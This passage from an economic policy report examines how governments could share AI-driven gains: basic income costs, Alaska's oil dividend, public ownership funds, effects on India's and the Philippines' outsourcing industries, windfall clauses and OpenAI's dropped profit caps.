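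The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or 10% of output. Sperling estimates that Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" would cost more than $3 trillion and Altman's proposed American Equity Fund about $3.6 trillion. A single person whose only income was the $12,000 would still be below the poverty line, so the payment would not meet Bidadanure's definition.

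These are gross costs, meaning everything the government pays out. Much of that money would go straight back, because many people would pay at least as much in extra tax as they received. The net cost is the amount that moves from some people to others. The table shows five adults with an average income of $100,000. A flat tax of 12% pays for the basic income.

| Income | Basic income | Extra tax | Net gain or loss |
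|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $3,600 | +$8,400 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $7,200 | +$4,800 |
| $90,000 | $12,000 | $10,800 | +$1,200 |
| $320,000 | $12,000 | $38,400 | −$26,400 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but the net cost, which is the amount that moves between people, is only $26,400, or 44% of the gross. If AI replaces the workers and the whole $500,000 goes to the fifth person, who owns the machines, the tax rate and the gross cost stay the same. But the other four each gain $12,000, so the net cost rises to $48,000, or 80% of the gross. As wages disappear, a larger share of the money spent on basic income therefore goes from rich to poor, even if the budget doesn't change.

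A government could achieve the same result by sending people only their net gain. The person on $30,000 would receive $8,400 and the one on $90,000 would receive $1,200. This is a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as income rises. The budget looks much smaller, although everyone ends up with the same income. But the government must know each person's current income. If it relies on last year's tax return, someone who loses a job in March may wait more than a year for full support.

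Sperling objects that money spent on universal payments could do more good elsewhere. By his estimate, the government could pay for the 20 million public jobs, a child allowance, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people for about $1 trillion less than a basic income. But he compares gross costs, which overstates how much more a basic income would cost than targeted help. A fairer comparison would use the net cost of each plan and count what the public jobs produce. Targeted programmes also miss people who don't fit a category or don't apply, as unemployment insurance does today.

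### Welfare, agency and feasibility

Jacobs and Imas, who both work at Google DeepMind, compare eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), a paper for the company's DeepMind Institute. They ask how each policy affects people's welfare and resilience, whether it gives people agency and democratic power, how feasible it is, and whether it would work in different economic scenarios. The table applies these criteria to the measures above, but its entries are based on the evidence already described and are not Jacobs and Imas' ratings.

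| Measure | Welfare | Agency | Feasibility | If jobs don't return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Softens a pay cut for a year or two | Workers choose their new job | Cheap, and the US has run it | Pays nothing |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Replace part of a lost wage | More time to choose, but with search rules | Quick where claims systems work well | Hard to justify at old wage levels |
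| Public jobs | Provide pay, company and useful services | Depends on whether people can refuse | Slow, because of training and management | Can continue if voters will pay for human staff |
| Basic income or negative income tax | Provides a minimum, well below most wages | People choose how to use their time | Simple to pay but expensive | Can continue while the government keeps paying |

A Google DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 policies for conditions ranging from a mild shock to a world with almost no work. It recommends introducing measures in stages, with a negative income tax as the foundation and targeted industrial policy to support it. This fits the reasoning above, because a negative income tax automatically pays out more as people lose income, whether for three months or permanently. However, the paper's ranking comes from an automated evaluation with multiple agents,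 so it is a structured judgement, not a measurement of how the policies perform.

Governments could also combine cash payments with public jobs. If everyone received $15,000 a year and a public job paid another $25,000, people who valued work or needed more money could take the job, and others could care for relatives, study or do nothing. Governments would also learn how many people wanted such work when they didn't have to do it. Doing both would cost more than either measure alone, but no one would have to decide in advance whether work is good for people.

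Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* sets out the argument that basic income relies on the state continuing to support citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Workers could once strike, and employers and governments had reason to educate them. People who live on a monthly payment can't withhold anything from whoever pays it. Public jobs would restore some of that bargaining power if the work were essential, as nursing is, but a strike by people in made-up jobs would put no pressure on the government.

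## Alaska's oil dividend and proposals for public ownership of AI

Governments can also pay people from property that the public owns. Alaska has done this since 1982 by investing part of its oil income and giving residents a yearly dividend. Several proposals for AI would do something similar with shares in companies.

### How the Alaska Permanent Fund works

In the 1970s, oil from Alaska's North Slope brought the state a windfall of nearly $900 million, which legislators soon spent. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to require that at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest this principal but can't spend it without another amendment. Realised investment earnings go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend.

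The fund began in 1977 with a deposit of $734,000. APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages it, put its audited value at $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, after a return of 12.4% that year. New mineral royalties added only $535 million, so the fund now grows mainly through its investments. About 35% of the money is in publicly traded shares and 20% in bonds, according to APFC's *Committed to Alaskans* (2026), and most of the rest is in private companies, property and infrastructure. A fall in the oil price therefore does little direct harm to the fund, although it hurts the rest of the state's budget.

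Each year Alaska can draw 5% of the Permanent Fund's average value over five of the previous six fiscal years. If a fund stays at $100 billion for four years and drops to $80 billion in the fifth, the average is $96 billion and the draw falls only from $5 billion to $4.8 billion. The draw was $3.8 billion in fiscal 2026, about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The draw pays for public services as well as the dividend.

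Alaska's latest dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Children qualify too, so a family of four can receive $4,800. More than 600,000 people were due a payment (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026). The payments total just under a fifth of the $4 billion the state set aside for the next year's draw.

### Employment in Alaska and a synthetic Alaska

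Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with other Alaskans. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares the state with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states. The weights make this average match Alaska as closely as possible on employment, age, sex, education and industry from 1977 to 1981, before the first dividend. For employment, the best match combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. In both the real and the synthetic Alaska, 63.9% of people aged 16 or over had a job in those years.

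The table shows the average difference between the two from 1982 to 2014.

| Outcome | Alaska minus synthetic Alaska | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | +0.1 percentage points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share of people working part-time | +1.8 percentage points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Weekly hours of people with a job | −0.8 hours | −1.8 to +0.2 |

To see how easily chance could produce such gaps, Jones and Marinescu repeated the employment calculation 1,836 times, in most cases pretending that the dividend had begun in another state or year. About 94% of these tests gave a bigger gap than Alaska's, compared with only 2% for part-time work. The share of people working part-time rose by about a sixth from 10.3%, mainly among married women. Some of these women may have cut their hours, while others may have taken part-time jobs when they otherwise wouldn't have worked.

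Studies of lottery winners suggest that the dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points, because people with more money choose to work less. Jones and Marinescu think employment held up because Alaskans spent the money locally, which created jobs. Other research implies that this spending would add about one percentage point to employment. Jones and Marinescu also found signs of lower employment in industries that sell outside the state, but almost no change in those that depend on local customers.

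This explanation is plausible, but the confidence interval is too wide to confirm it. A fall of 1.7 points is well inside the interval, so the dividend could have discouraged work as the lottery studies predict. The results rule out a collapse in employment, but the average family received only about $3,900 a year, which few could live on. Much of the money also came from investments outside Alaska. If a national fund took its assets from domestic shareholders, those shareholders would have less to spend, and the boost to local jobs would probably be smaller.

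### Ten years of reduced dividends

State law still contains an older formula for the dividend:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (fund's net income over five years) / (number of eligible residents)

With $22 billion of income and 630,000 eligible residents, the formula would give each resident about $3,670. A 2026 budget document from the Alaska Legislature lists the full amount as about $3,650. The state followed the formula until 2016 and has paid much less since.

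| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,000 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2025 | About $3,800 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | About $3,650 | $1,200 |

The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), and the 2025 figures come from Fortune (2025).

Governor Bill Walker made the first cut to the dividend when he faced a budget shortfall after oil prices fell. Legislators had approved $1.36 billion for dividends, and Walker vetoed about half of it. A senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The constitution forbids earmarking state revenue, and the amendment made an exception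 only for money going into the fund. Legislators therefore have to approve money for the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

Since then, the dividend has competed with everything else the state pays for. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it each time (Sabbatini, 2026, *First the House budget had no PFD*). In spring 2026 a House committee voted six to five for a full payment, but most of the money was to come from a reserve that legislators can use only with a three-quarters majority in both chambers. Committee leaders said openly that they didn't have enough votes. With many state-owned schools in disrepair, one lawmaker asked whether Alaskans wanted a school for their children or large dividend cheques (KMXT, 2026). The legislature chose a $1,200 dividend, which saved $1.5 billion compared with the governor's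 budget, according to Alaska Landmine's *The Sunday Minefield* (2026). Legislators usually set aside a total to divide among recipients, but in 2025 they wrote the $1,000 payment directly into the budget bill, Chilkat Valley News reports.

The money Alaska saves by cutting the dividend pays for schools and roads, but the cut takes a much larger share of income from poor families. Reducing the dividend from $3,650 to $1,200 has the same effect on household budgets as a tax of $2,450 on each resident. For a family of four, that is $9,800, or about 20% of an income of $50,000, compared with 2% of an income of $500,000. Alaska has no personal income tax that could spread the burden differently.

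The dividend lost half or more of its value even though it was popular. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of Alaskans said it had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives, and only 20% said it had made none. The principal has fared much better, because taking money from it requires a constitutional amendment. Even so, protecting the principal against inflation in fiscal 2026 would have taken a transfer of about $1.5 billion from the earnings reserve, and legislators transferred nothing.

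Several politicians want to settle the dispute over the dividend permanently. Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* that Walker, running for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the programme with a final payment of $10,000. That equals about eight years of dividends at the 2026 rate, or less than three under the formula. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins plans to seek a constitutional amendment on the fund. The fund's trustees want to merge the principal and the earnings reserve, so that the yearly draw no longer depends on one account that could run out. But APFC says the legislature would keep its power over spending. Keithley (2026) therefore argues in *The Friday column* that merging the accounts would protect the government's revenue but not families, unless the amendment also guaranteed the dividend.

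A guarantee would take some spending decisions away from elected representatives, which is why the drafters of Alaska's constitution opposed earmarking. But if AI had eliminated most wages, a cut like Walker's would halve many families' main source of income.

### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital gives everyone a share in productive assets and pays them part of the return. Alaska comes close, but its residents don't own shares in the fund and have no legal right to a particular payment. In a full version, each person might hold one equal, permanent share in a national fund. A tax-funded basic income could pay the same amount at first, but growth, market losses and attempts to avoid paying would affect the two systems differently.

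Payments from a capital fund grow with the capital stock. If the fund owns a tenth of all machines and companies, and their total value increases fivefold while the payout rate stays the same, everyone's payment increases fivefold. A basic income of $12,000 stays at $12,000 unless the law links it to something that grows. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking it to total capital income, but expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

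Holders share in a fund's losses as well as its growth. A basic income can continue unchanged through a crash if the government borrows, whereas a fund has less to pay out. Averaging the fund's value over several years only delays the cut. If a fund lost 40% of its value and never recovered, a payment based on a five-year average would fall by 8% of its original amount each year until it was 40% lower. Alaska's fund had a negative return in fiscal 2022, and the Juneau Empire later reported warnings that the earnings reserve could run out within four years. The reserve has not run out, partly because returns have since been strong.

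Taxing owners every year gives them a continuing reason to hide profits or move them abroad. A public fund that owns a tenth of a company keeps that stake wherever the company builds its data centres. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect less evasion under public ownership than under taxation, though they call this prediction speculative. Managers could still shift profits into businesses in which the fund has no stake, and companies could try to avoid handing over the shares in the first place. One proposal would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that moving its headquarters wouldn't reduce what it owes.

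Growiec and colleagues would not let people sell or accumulate stakes, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people soon sold theirs cheaply to get cash. Under Walker's plan for Alaska, everyone would similarly have given up the dividend, all at once. At 4% a year, $10,000 would earn $400, a third of the 2026 dividend. But a ban on sales would stop someone who urgently needs money for medical treatment from using their most valuable asset. A basic income has no underlying stake to sell, although lenders might offer cash in return for future payments.

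### Why ownership matters more under full automation

The case for broad ownership becomes stronger as wages shrink. In Growiec and colleagues' full-automation scenario, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital. Spreading capital more evenly would then reduce inequality directly, while spreading skills more evenly would have little effect.

The Gini coefficient shows how much. If all income came from capital and a public fund owned a fraction f of it and paid everyone equally,

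Gini with the fund = (1 − f) × Gini without it

If the coefficient started at 0.90, a fund that owned 30% of capital would reduce it to 0.63, which is still equal to the highest value recorded for any country.

A tax on capital income could achieve the same result if the government collected it in full and paid the money out equally. Growiec and colleagues prefer broad ownership because a tax leaves the assets with a small group that has an incentive to fight it. A fund doesn't remove that conflict, since private owners would still hold the rest of the assets and might try to take back the public's share. But to do that they would have to change who owns the assets, whereas they could reduce their tax just by finding a loophole or winning a lower rate.

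This reasoning also affects which assets a fund should hold. If software's share of income eventually vanishes, shares in companies that only develop AI models could become nearly worthless, even in a very rich economy. So a fund would also need to own chipmakers, data centres, robot factories and energy companies. Holding shares in every large company would be safer than guessing which kind of capital will stay scarce.

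### Proposals as of late 2026

In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash, and every adult would receive both cash and shares. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for a network that promotes basic income, Mureithi (2026) says Altman still argues that people should own part of the productivity AI creates. Mureithi warns that payments could become a convenient way for AI companies to win public acceptance while keeping ownership and most of the gains.

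Growiec and colleagues describe several other schemes. M. B. Garman, an emeritus academic at the University of California, Berkeley, wants large companies to transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue everyone equal "supershares". Korinek and Lockwood suggest spreading shares in AI companies widely before most of the gains arrive. They see this partly as insurance, because the shares may be valuable just when people need them, if AI takes most jobs. If AI disappoints, the shares are worth little but people keep their wages. The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers but competition between AI companies kept their profits low.

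The US government already gives some citizens capital and owns part of a chipmaker, but doesn't yet combine the two.

| Scheme | Sponsor | Source of assets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund | Sam Altman | Yearly levy on large companies, paid in shares, and on land | Proposal |
| Supershares | M. B. Garman | Compulsory transfer of stock from large companies | Self-published plan |
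| Widely held shares in AI companies | Korinek and Lockwood | Not specified in detail | Academic proposal |
| Citizen's Dividend | AI Futures Project | Auctions of permits for chips and robots | Part of a scenario that needs an international agreement |
| "Trump Accounts" | US Congress and President Trump | $1,000 from the Treasury for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Law since July 2025 |
| Stake of about 10% in Intel | US government | Shares in exchange for grants it had already awarded | Acquired in August 2025 |

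The children's accounts hold funds of American shares. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the time the child turns 18, and an annual payout of 4% would then be $96. Account holders can withdraw the money as adults, so the accounts lack the protection that Growiec and colleagues consider essential. The government owns the Intel stake, and citizens have no individual claim on it.

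### What a national fund could pay

A fund that pays out 4% of its value a year can keep growing if its investments earn more than that after inflation. The table shows such a payout divided among 340 million Americans.

| Size of fund | Yearly payout | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $20 billion | $59 |
| $10 trillion | $400 billion | $1,180 |
| $50 trillion | $2 trillion | $5,900 |
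| $128 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $15,000 |

The smallest of these funds could be a 10% stake in AI companies with a combined value of $5 trillion, which would pay each person enough for a meal out. The fund would need slightly more than $10 trillion to match Alaska's $1,200 dividend. Alaska's fund holds about $146,000 for each recipient, and the United States would need nearly $50 trillion to have as much per person. Alaska draws $5,900 per recipient from its fund but spends most of that on services, so residents receive much less in cash.

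Rapid growth would raise these payments. If a $10 trillion fund grew by 10% a year after its payouts and the population stayed the same, it would pay about $7,900 per person after twenty years. People who lost their jobs in the first few years would need other help in the meantime.

A country could also build up its stake gradually. Suppose a fund received 2.5% of every large company each year, as Altman proposed, but kept all the shares. After n years it would own

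1 − 0.975ⁿ

of those companies. That comes to about 22% after ten years and half after 27. Investors would anticipate the later transfers, however, and a company would be worth less to its founders if they expected to lose half of it over a generation. In this respect the levy resembles a tax on capital and could discourage investment in a similar way.

### Paying too much, picking badly and protecting favourites

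A government that buys shares can easily pay too much, because share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI. Suppose the government borrows $100 billion at 4% to buy a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, and the shares return 5%. The public gains $1 billion a year, about $3 per American, but takes on considerable risk. If the company's owners know about problems that officials don't, even that gain may disappear. Alaska avoided this problem because it financed its fund with royalties from its own oil rather than debt. Taking shares through a levy also avoids overpaying, but existing shareholders bear the cost.

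Politicians might also choose companies for the wrong reasons, such as jobs in a marginal district or donations from a founder. A fund can limit this by holding every large company in proportion to its size. Alaska gives its managers more discretion, and the results are respectable but don't show much advantage over following a benchmark. The fund beat its long-term target in fiscal 2026 but returned 12.42% when its performance benchmark returned 12.90%. On roughly $85 billion, even this small difference is about $400 million, or some $650 for each dividend recipient. One year of returns is too little to judge the managers' skill.

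Favouritism is harder to prevent through a fund's design. If citizens live on the profits of AI companies, a safety rule or antitrust case that reduces those profits also reduces everyone's payment, so voters may side with the companies. A fund that holds shares in all the competitors has no reason to protect one against another, but it still gains when prices stay high. Investing only abroad, as Norway's fund does, reduces the conflict, but a US fund that did this would miss many of the most valuable AI companies.

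Taxes create some of the same temptation. A government that takes 21% of a company's profits in tax gains from them much as a shareholder with a 21% stake would, and a basic income funded by those taxes would give voters a similar interest in high profits. Ownership adds a vote on how the company operates. A public fund could give up that vote by holding non-voting shares, which would make it harder for politicians to interfere in business decisions. But the existing owners would keep control of the machines, and the public would still depend on them and on the government for continued payments.

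## Countries that export office work: India and the Philippines

A government can most easily tax AI companies, or take shares in them, when they are based in its own country. Most people live in countries with few such companies, and some of these countries earn much of their foreign income by doing office work for richer ones. India is the largest exporter of this work, followed by the Philippines. If AI did this work more cheaply, the two countries would lose jobs and export earnings. By late 2026 their office-work export industries were still growing, but hiring had slowed.

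### What the two countries earn

| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Software, accounting, engineering and analysis | Call centres and back offices |
| Jobs | 5.8 million in software exports | 1.89 million |
| Yearly earnings | $205 billion from software exports | $40.3 billion |
| Compared with GDP | 5.2%, or about 8.5% with other business services | About 8% |

The Indian figures are estimates by the bank ING, reported in Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). The Philippine figures come from the industry association IBPAP, and appear in its *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) and the Inquirer's *IT-business process management revenues top $40B in 2025*. These jobs employ only about 1% of India's workers and 4% of the Philippines', but they pay well by local standards and bring in dollars that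 pay for imports such as oil.

Philippine employment has kept rising, but more slowly each year.

| Year | Jobs | Growth in jobs | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.70 million | 8% | 9% |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | 7% | 7% |
| 2025 | 1.89 million | 4% | 6% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 million | 3% | 5% |

The Philippine industry once aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. Its best case is now 2.14 million. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) describes a slower scenario in which revenue grows by 7% from 2025 to 2028 while employment falls to 1.85 million. Revenue per worker rises by about 10% in both scenarios, so they differ mainly in how much work foreign clients send. Neither scenario includes a large rise in productivity. If revenue per worker rose by 50%, even the best-case revenue would support only about 1.6 million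 jobs.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, and found that AI assistance let them resolve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, 1.46 million people could do the work of the 1.68 million now in Philippine call centres and back offices. Employment would fall unless clients wanted 15% more work done. The AI in that study suggested replies to a human agent, and a system that handled whole conversations would save far more labour.

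AI isn't the only reason hiring has slowed. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan argues that the old jobs target was too ambitious, and that proposed US limits on foreign call centres may make clients delay expansion. North America buys about two thirds of the industry's services.

India's technology industry grew by 6.1% in the year to March 2026 and employed 2.3% more people, according to Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). Growth has since looked weaker. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the five largest IT services firms added 16,055 employees between April and September. That is about 1% of their staff. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), using data from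 the staffing firm Xpheno, reports a 3% fall in headcount at major IT companies in 2026. The two counts probably cover different firms and months. Revenue at Tata Consultancy Services, the largest firm, rose only 0.5% in the September quarter from the quarter before, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

Clients now expect lower prices because AI speeds up the work, according to a BNP Paribas study of 15 Indian companies described in IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). Suppose a client pays $10 million a year for a team of 200. With AI, 150 people can do the same work, and the client bargains the price down to $8 million. The Indian firm then needs 25% more work to restore its revenue, but 33% more to keep all 200 people employed. If its work grows by an amount between those two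 figures, its revenue rises but it needs fewer people than before.

Deepali Bhargava, an economist at ING, calls fears for both countries premature. India's digital service exports have grown by 45% since 2022, compared with 32% worldwide, and its firms are moving from data entry to analytics and engineering design. This is good evidence that AI has not yet caused a collapse, but weaker evidence about the future, because AI could take over analytics and design too.

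### How poor countries caught up

A poor country can grow faster than a rich one because it can import existing machines and methods rather than invent its own. It can then combine them with cheap labour and sell the products abroad. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) calls factory exports the one development model that has been enormously successful over the past fifty years. Foreign advisers once told South Korea that its comparative advantage was growing rice. The country industrialised instead, starting with simple goods and moving to complex ones as its workers learned. Exports also brought in foreign currency and tax revenue.

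India and the Philippines did something similar by exporting office work. But work is easiest to send abroad when a company can write down the steps and receive the result on a screen, and such work is also the easiest for AI to take over.

Korinek and Stiglitz show how better machines can make a whole country poorer. In their model, world output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

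A poor country that owns no capital exports its labour and earns the world wage, (1 − α)Y/L, for each worker, where α is capital's share of income, Y is world output and L is the world's number of workers. Automation raises α. Suppose the world has three units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output grows by 12%, but the wage, and therefore the poor country's income, falls by 7%. With ten units of capital per worker, output would grow by 26% and the wage would rise by 5%, because automation would let the abundant capital be used with fewer scarce workers.

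Further investment can push wages back up in the long run. But Korinek and Stiglitz find that labour can still lose permanently if land or natural resources limit production, and that unskilled workers can lose to skilled ones.

A government can tax the people who gain from AI to help the workers it displaces when both groups live in the same country, but no world government exists to do this across borders.

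Full automation would end this kind of catch-up. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. If a rich country has ten times as much capital per person as a poor one and both stocks grow by 10% a year, it will still be ten times as rich after fifty years. The poor country could become much richer, but it would have no special advantage in closing the gap. Countries with valuable natural resources might do better, although foreigners own some of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

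Poor countries were never guaranteed to catch up with rich ones. Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found that poor countries in general began to catch up only around 2000. AI could therefore end a fairly recent trend before many countries have benefited much.

### When foreigners own the AI

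A country's output can rise while its residents' income falls. Growiec and colleagues allow for this by subtracting foreign owners' earnings from the country's income. In the example below, foreigners own a quarter of the country's physical capital and 90% of the AI it uses.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from physical capital | 40 | 60 |
| Income from AI | 0 | 60 |
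| Total output | 100 | 150 |
| Paid to foreign owners | 10 | 69 |
| Left for residents | 90 | 81 |

Output grows by half, but residents have 10% less. If the AI runs in data centres abroad, its earnings count as imports, so the country's official output is smaller, but residents are no better off. Growiec and colleagues point out that the effect on residents of such a country is the same whether the AI's earnings go to foreign owners or the AI system keeps them.

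A 13% tax on the 69 units paid to foreigners would bring residents' income back to 90. The tax is modest, but foreign owners have many ways to avoid it. Residents would also have more if competition lowered the price of AI.

### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

AI could also help poor countries most, because they have the fewest experts. Low-income countries have roughly a tenth as many doctors per person as rich ones. A farmer who has never met an agronomist gains more from good advice about soil and pests than a farmer who employs one. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that governments adapt such advice to local crops and weather, as public advisers once did for American farmers.

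Early trials are encouraging. Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi and found that staff who had an AI system checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, although patients did not report significantly better recovery. OpenAI helped run the study. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues found that six weeks of after-school lessons with an AI tutor raised pupils' English scores substantially, but the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the gain was not all due to AI. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser and found no average effect on their results, though stronger businesses improved and weaker ones did worse.

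These gains could reach many more people than office exports employ. If India lost half its software exports, it would lose earnings equal to 2.6% of GDP, which a productivity gain of about 3% in the rest of the economy would match. However, better harvests wouldn't replace a laid-off programmer's income, and better schools wouldn't bring in the dollars India needs to pay for oil. Expert advice is also of little use to people who can't act on it, such as a patient who gets a correct diagnosis but can't afford the medicine.

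The gains and losses may also come at different times. Poor countries could gain a great deal from AI while nurses and teachers use it as a tool. If it later replaced most workers, people could still get advice from AI but might have little income to act on it.

### Sharing the gains across borders

Since June 2025, the Philippines has charged 12% value-added tax on digital services that foreign companies sell to its residents. India went further by taxing foreign companies' revenue from online advertising at 6% from 2016 and from online commerce at 2% from 2020. The United States threatened tariffs in response, and India had dropped both taxes by April 2025. Countries that depend on American customers for their exports are limited in how much they can tax American companies.

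Sales taxes also can't replace lost exports. Suppose a bank in Chicago stops paying a Manila firm $10 million a year and buys an AI service from California for $2 million. The Philippines can't tax that sale, because neither the buyer nor the seller is there. International rules could instead use a formula to divide each company's taxable worldwide profit among countries. Korinek and Stiglitz favour this idea but warn that a formula based only on sales could disadvantage developing countries, which buy less.

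A global fund could pay people directly, no matter where AI companies earned their profits. One per cent of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year. Dividing that among the poorest four billion people would give each person $300, slightly more than the yearly payment in GiveDirectly's Kenyan study. That would greatly improve many lives but wouldn't replace a programmer's salary.

Rich countries have rarely been willing to give that much. In 1970 they adopted a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. In 2024 they gave 0.33%, or about $212 billion, and several have since made deep cuts. A fund that relied on yearly contributions would probably meet the same resistance, so some researchers have looked for ways to commit companies before they have much to give.

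### The windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap

Under a windfall clause, an AI company signs a binding promise to give away part of its profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the idea in 2020. In one of their illustrations, a company gives away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above 10%.

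With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion in a year would owe

0.01 × $1,080 billion + 0.20 × $800 billion ≈ $171 billion

That is about $21 for each person in the world. No company has earned anywhere near $2 trillion in a year, so a company might readily sign the promise, thinking it will probably never have to pay. Once payment is due, though, its owners have a lot to gain by getting out of the promise. They could move profits into a company that hasn't signed, or persuade whoever holds the claim to give it up.

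OpenAI's history is the closest real test. It began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a company under the non-profit's control that could take money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI said it expected lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose mission was to benefit humanity.

OpenAI weakened the promise before the promise had produced any money. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its terms so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to about 620 times after ten years. In May 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the caps, saying they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not with many competitors. Investors were also pressing for change. The Japanese group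 SoftBank could cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

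To compare the two arrangements, suppose the caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. The table leaves out the right to extra shares and the fact that selling new shares reduces the foundation's percentage.

| Total the company eventually pays its owners | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
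| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation is better off with shares if OpenAI is merely very successful, but it would have received far more under the caps if OpenAI were to capture a large part of the world's income. People without wages would most need the money in that second case.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because they oversee charities. They obtained commitments on safety and on the non-profit's control, but they did not preserve the profit caps. A windfall clause might be harder to undo if an independent fund held the claim and could sue for payment, because OpenAI's own non-profit was able to give up its claim by agreement. Even the original caps did not entitle any particular country to money. The foundation's first commitment, of $25 billion, is for curing diseases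 and protecting society against risks from AI, and its board decides how much of that reaches India or the Philippines.

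## Governments that do not depend on their citizens' work: Kuwait and Norway

OpenAI dropped its profit caps before they had funded anything, and a government could likewise stop sharing the income from AI. Governments now have good reasons to look after most of their citizens, because they need people's taxes and work. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI would remove those reasons. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test, since their governments already get much of their money without relying on citizens' work.

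### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine first explain why governments spend money on people. Most states tax what people earn and produce, so they gain when schools, roads and reliable courts make people more productive. If a government spends $120,000 on a child's schooling, and the child later earns $15,000 more a year for 40 years as a result, the government collects an extra $180,000 at a tax rate of 30%. The skills people gain also give them bargaining power, because employers compete to hire them and lose money when they strike.

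If AI does the work instead of citizens, schooling no longer raises earnings, and the government gets no return on what it spends on schools. Its revenue comes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Those firms have no reason to train staff, and a strike does them no harm. A state that taxes its AI industry to support people could also fall behind one that spends the money on more AI. Drago and Laine conclude that governments and companies would stop investing in people, who would have little money or leverage to object.

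The claim about leverage has some historical support. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal miners helped to win democratic rights because they could cut off a country's energy. *Fueling the neoliberal turn* (Smith-Nonini and Nonini, 2014) recommends his account to today's labour movements. Coal travelled from a few mines along a few railways, so miners and railway workers could stop factories across the country. Oil needs fewer workers than coal, and tankers can change course to avoid a strike. Data centres may need even fewer workers than oil.

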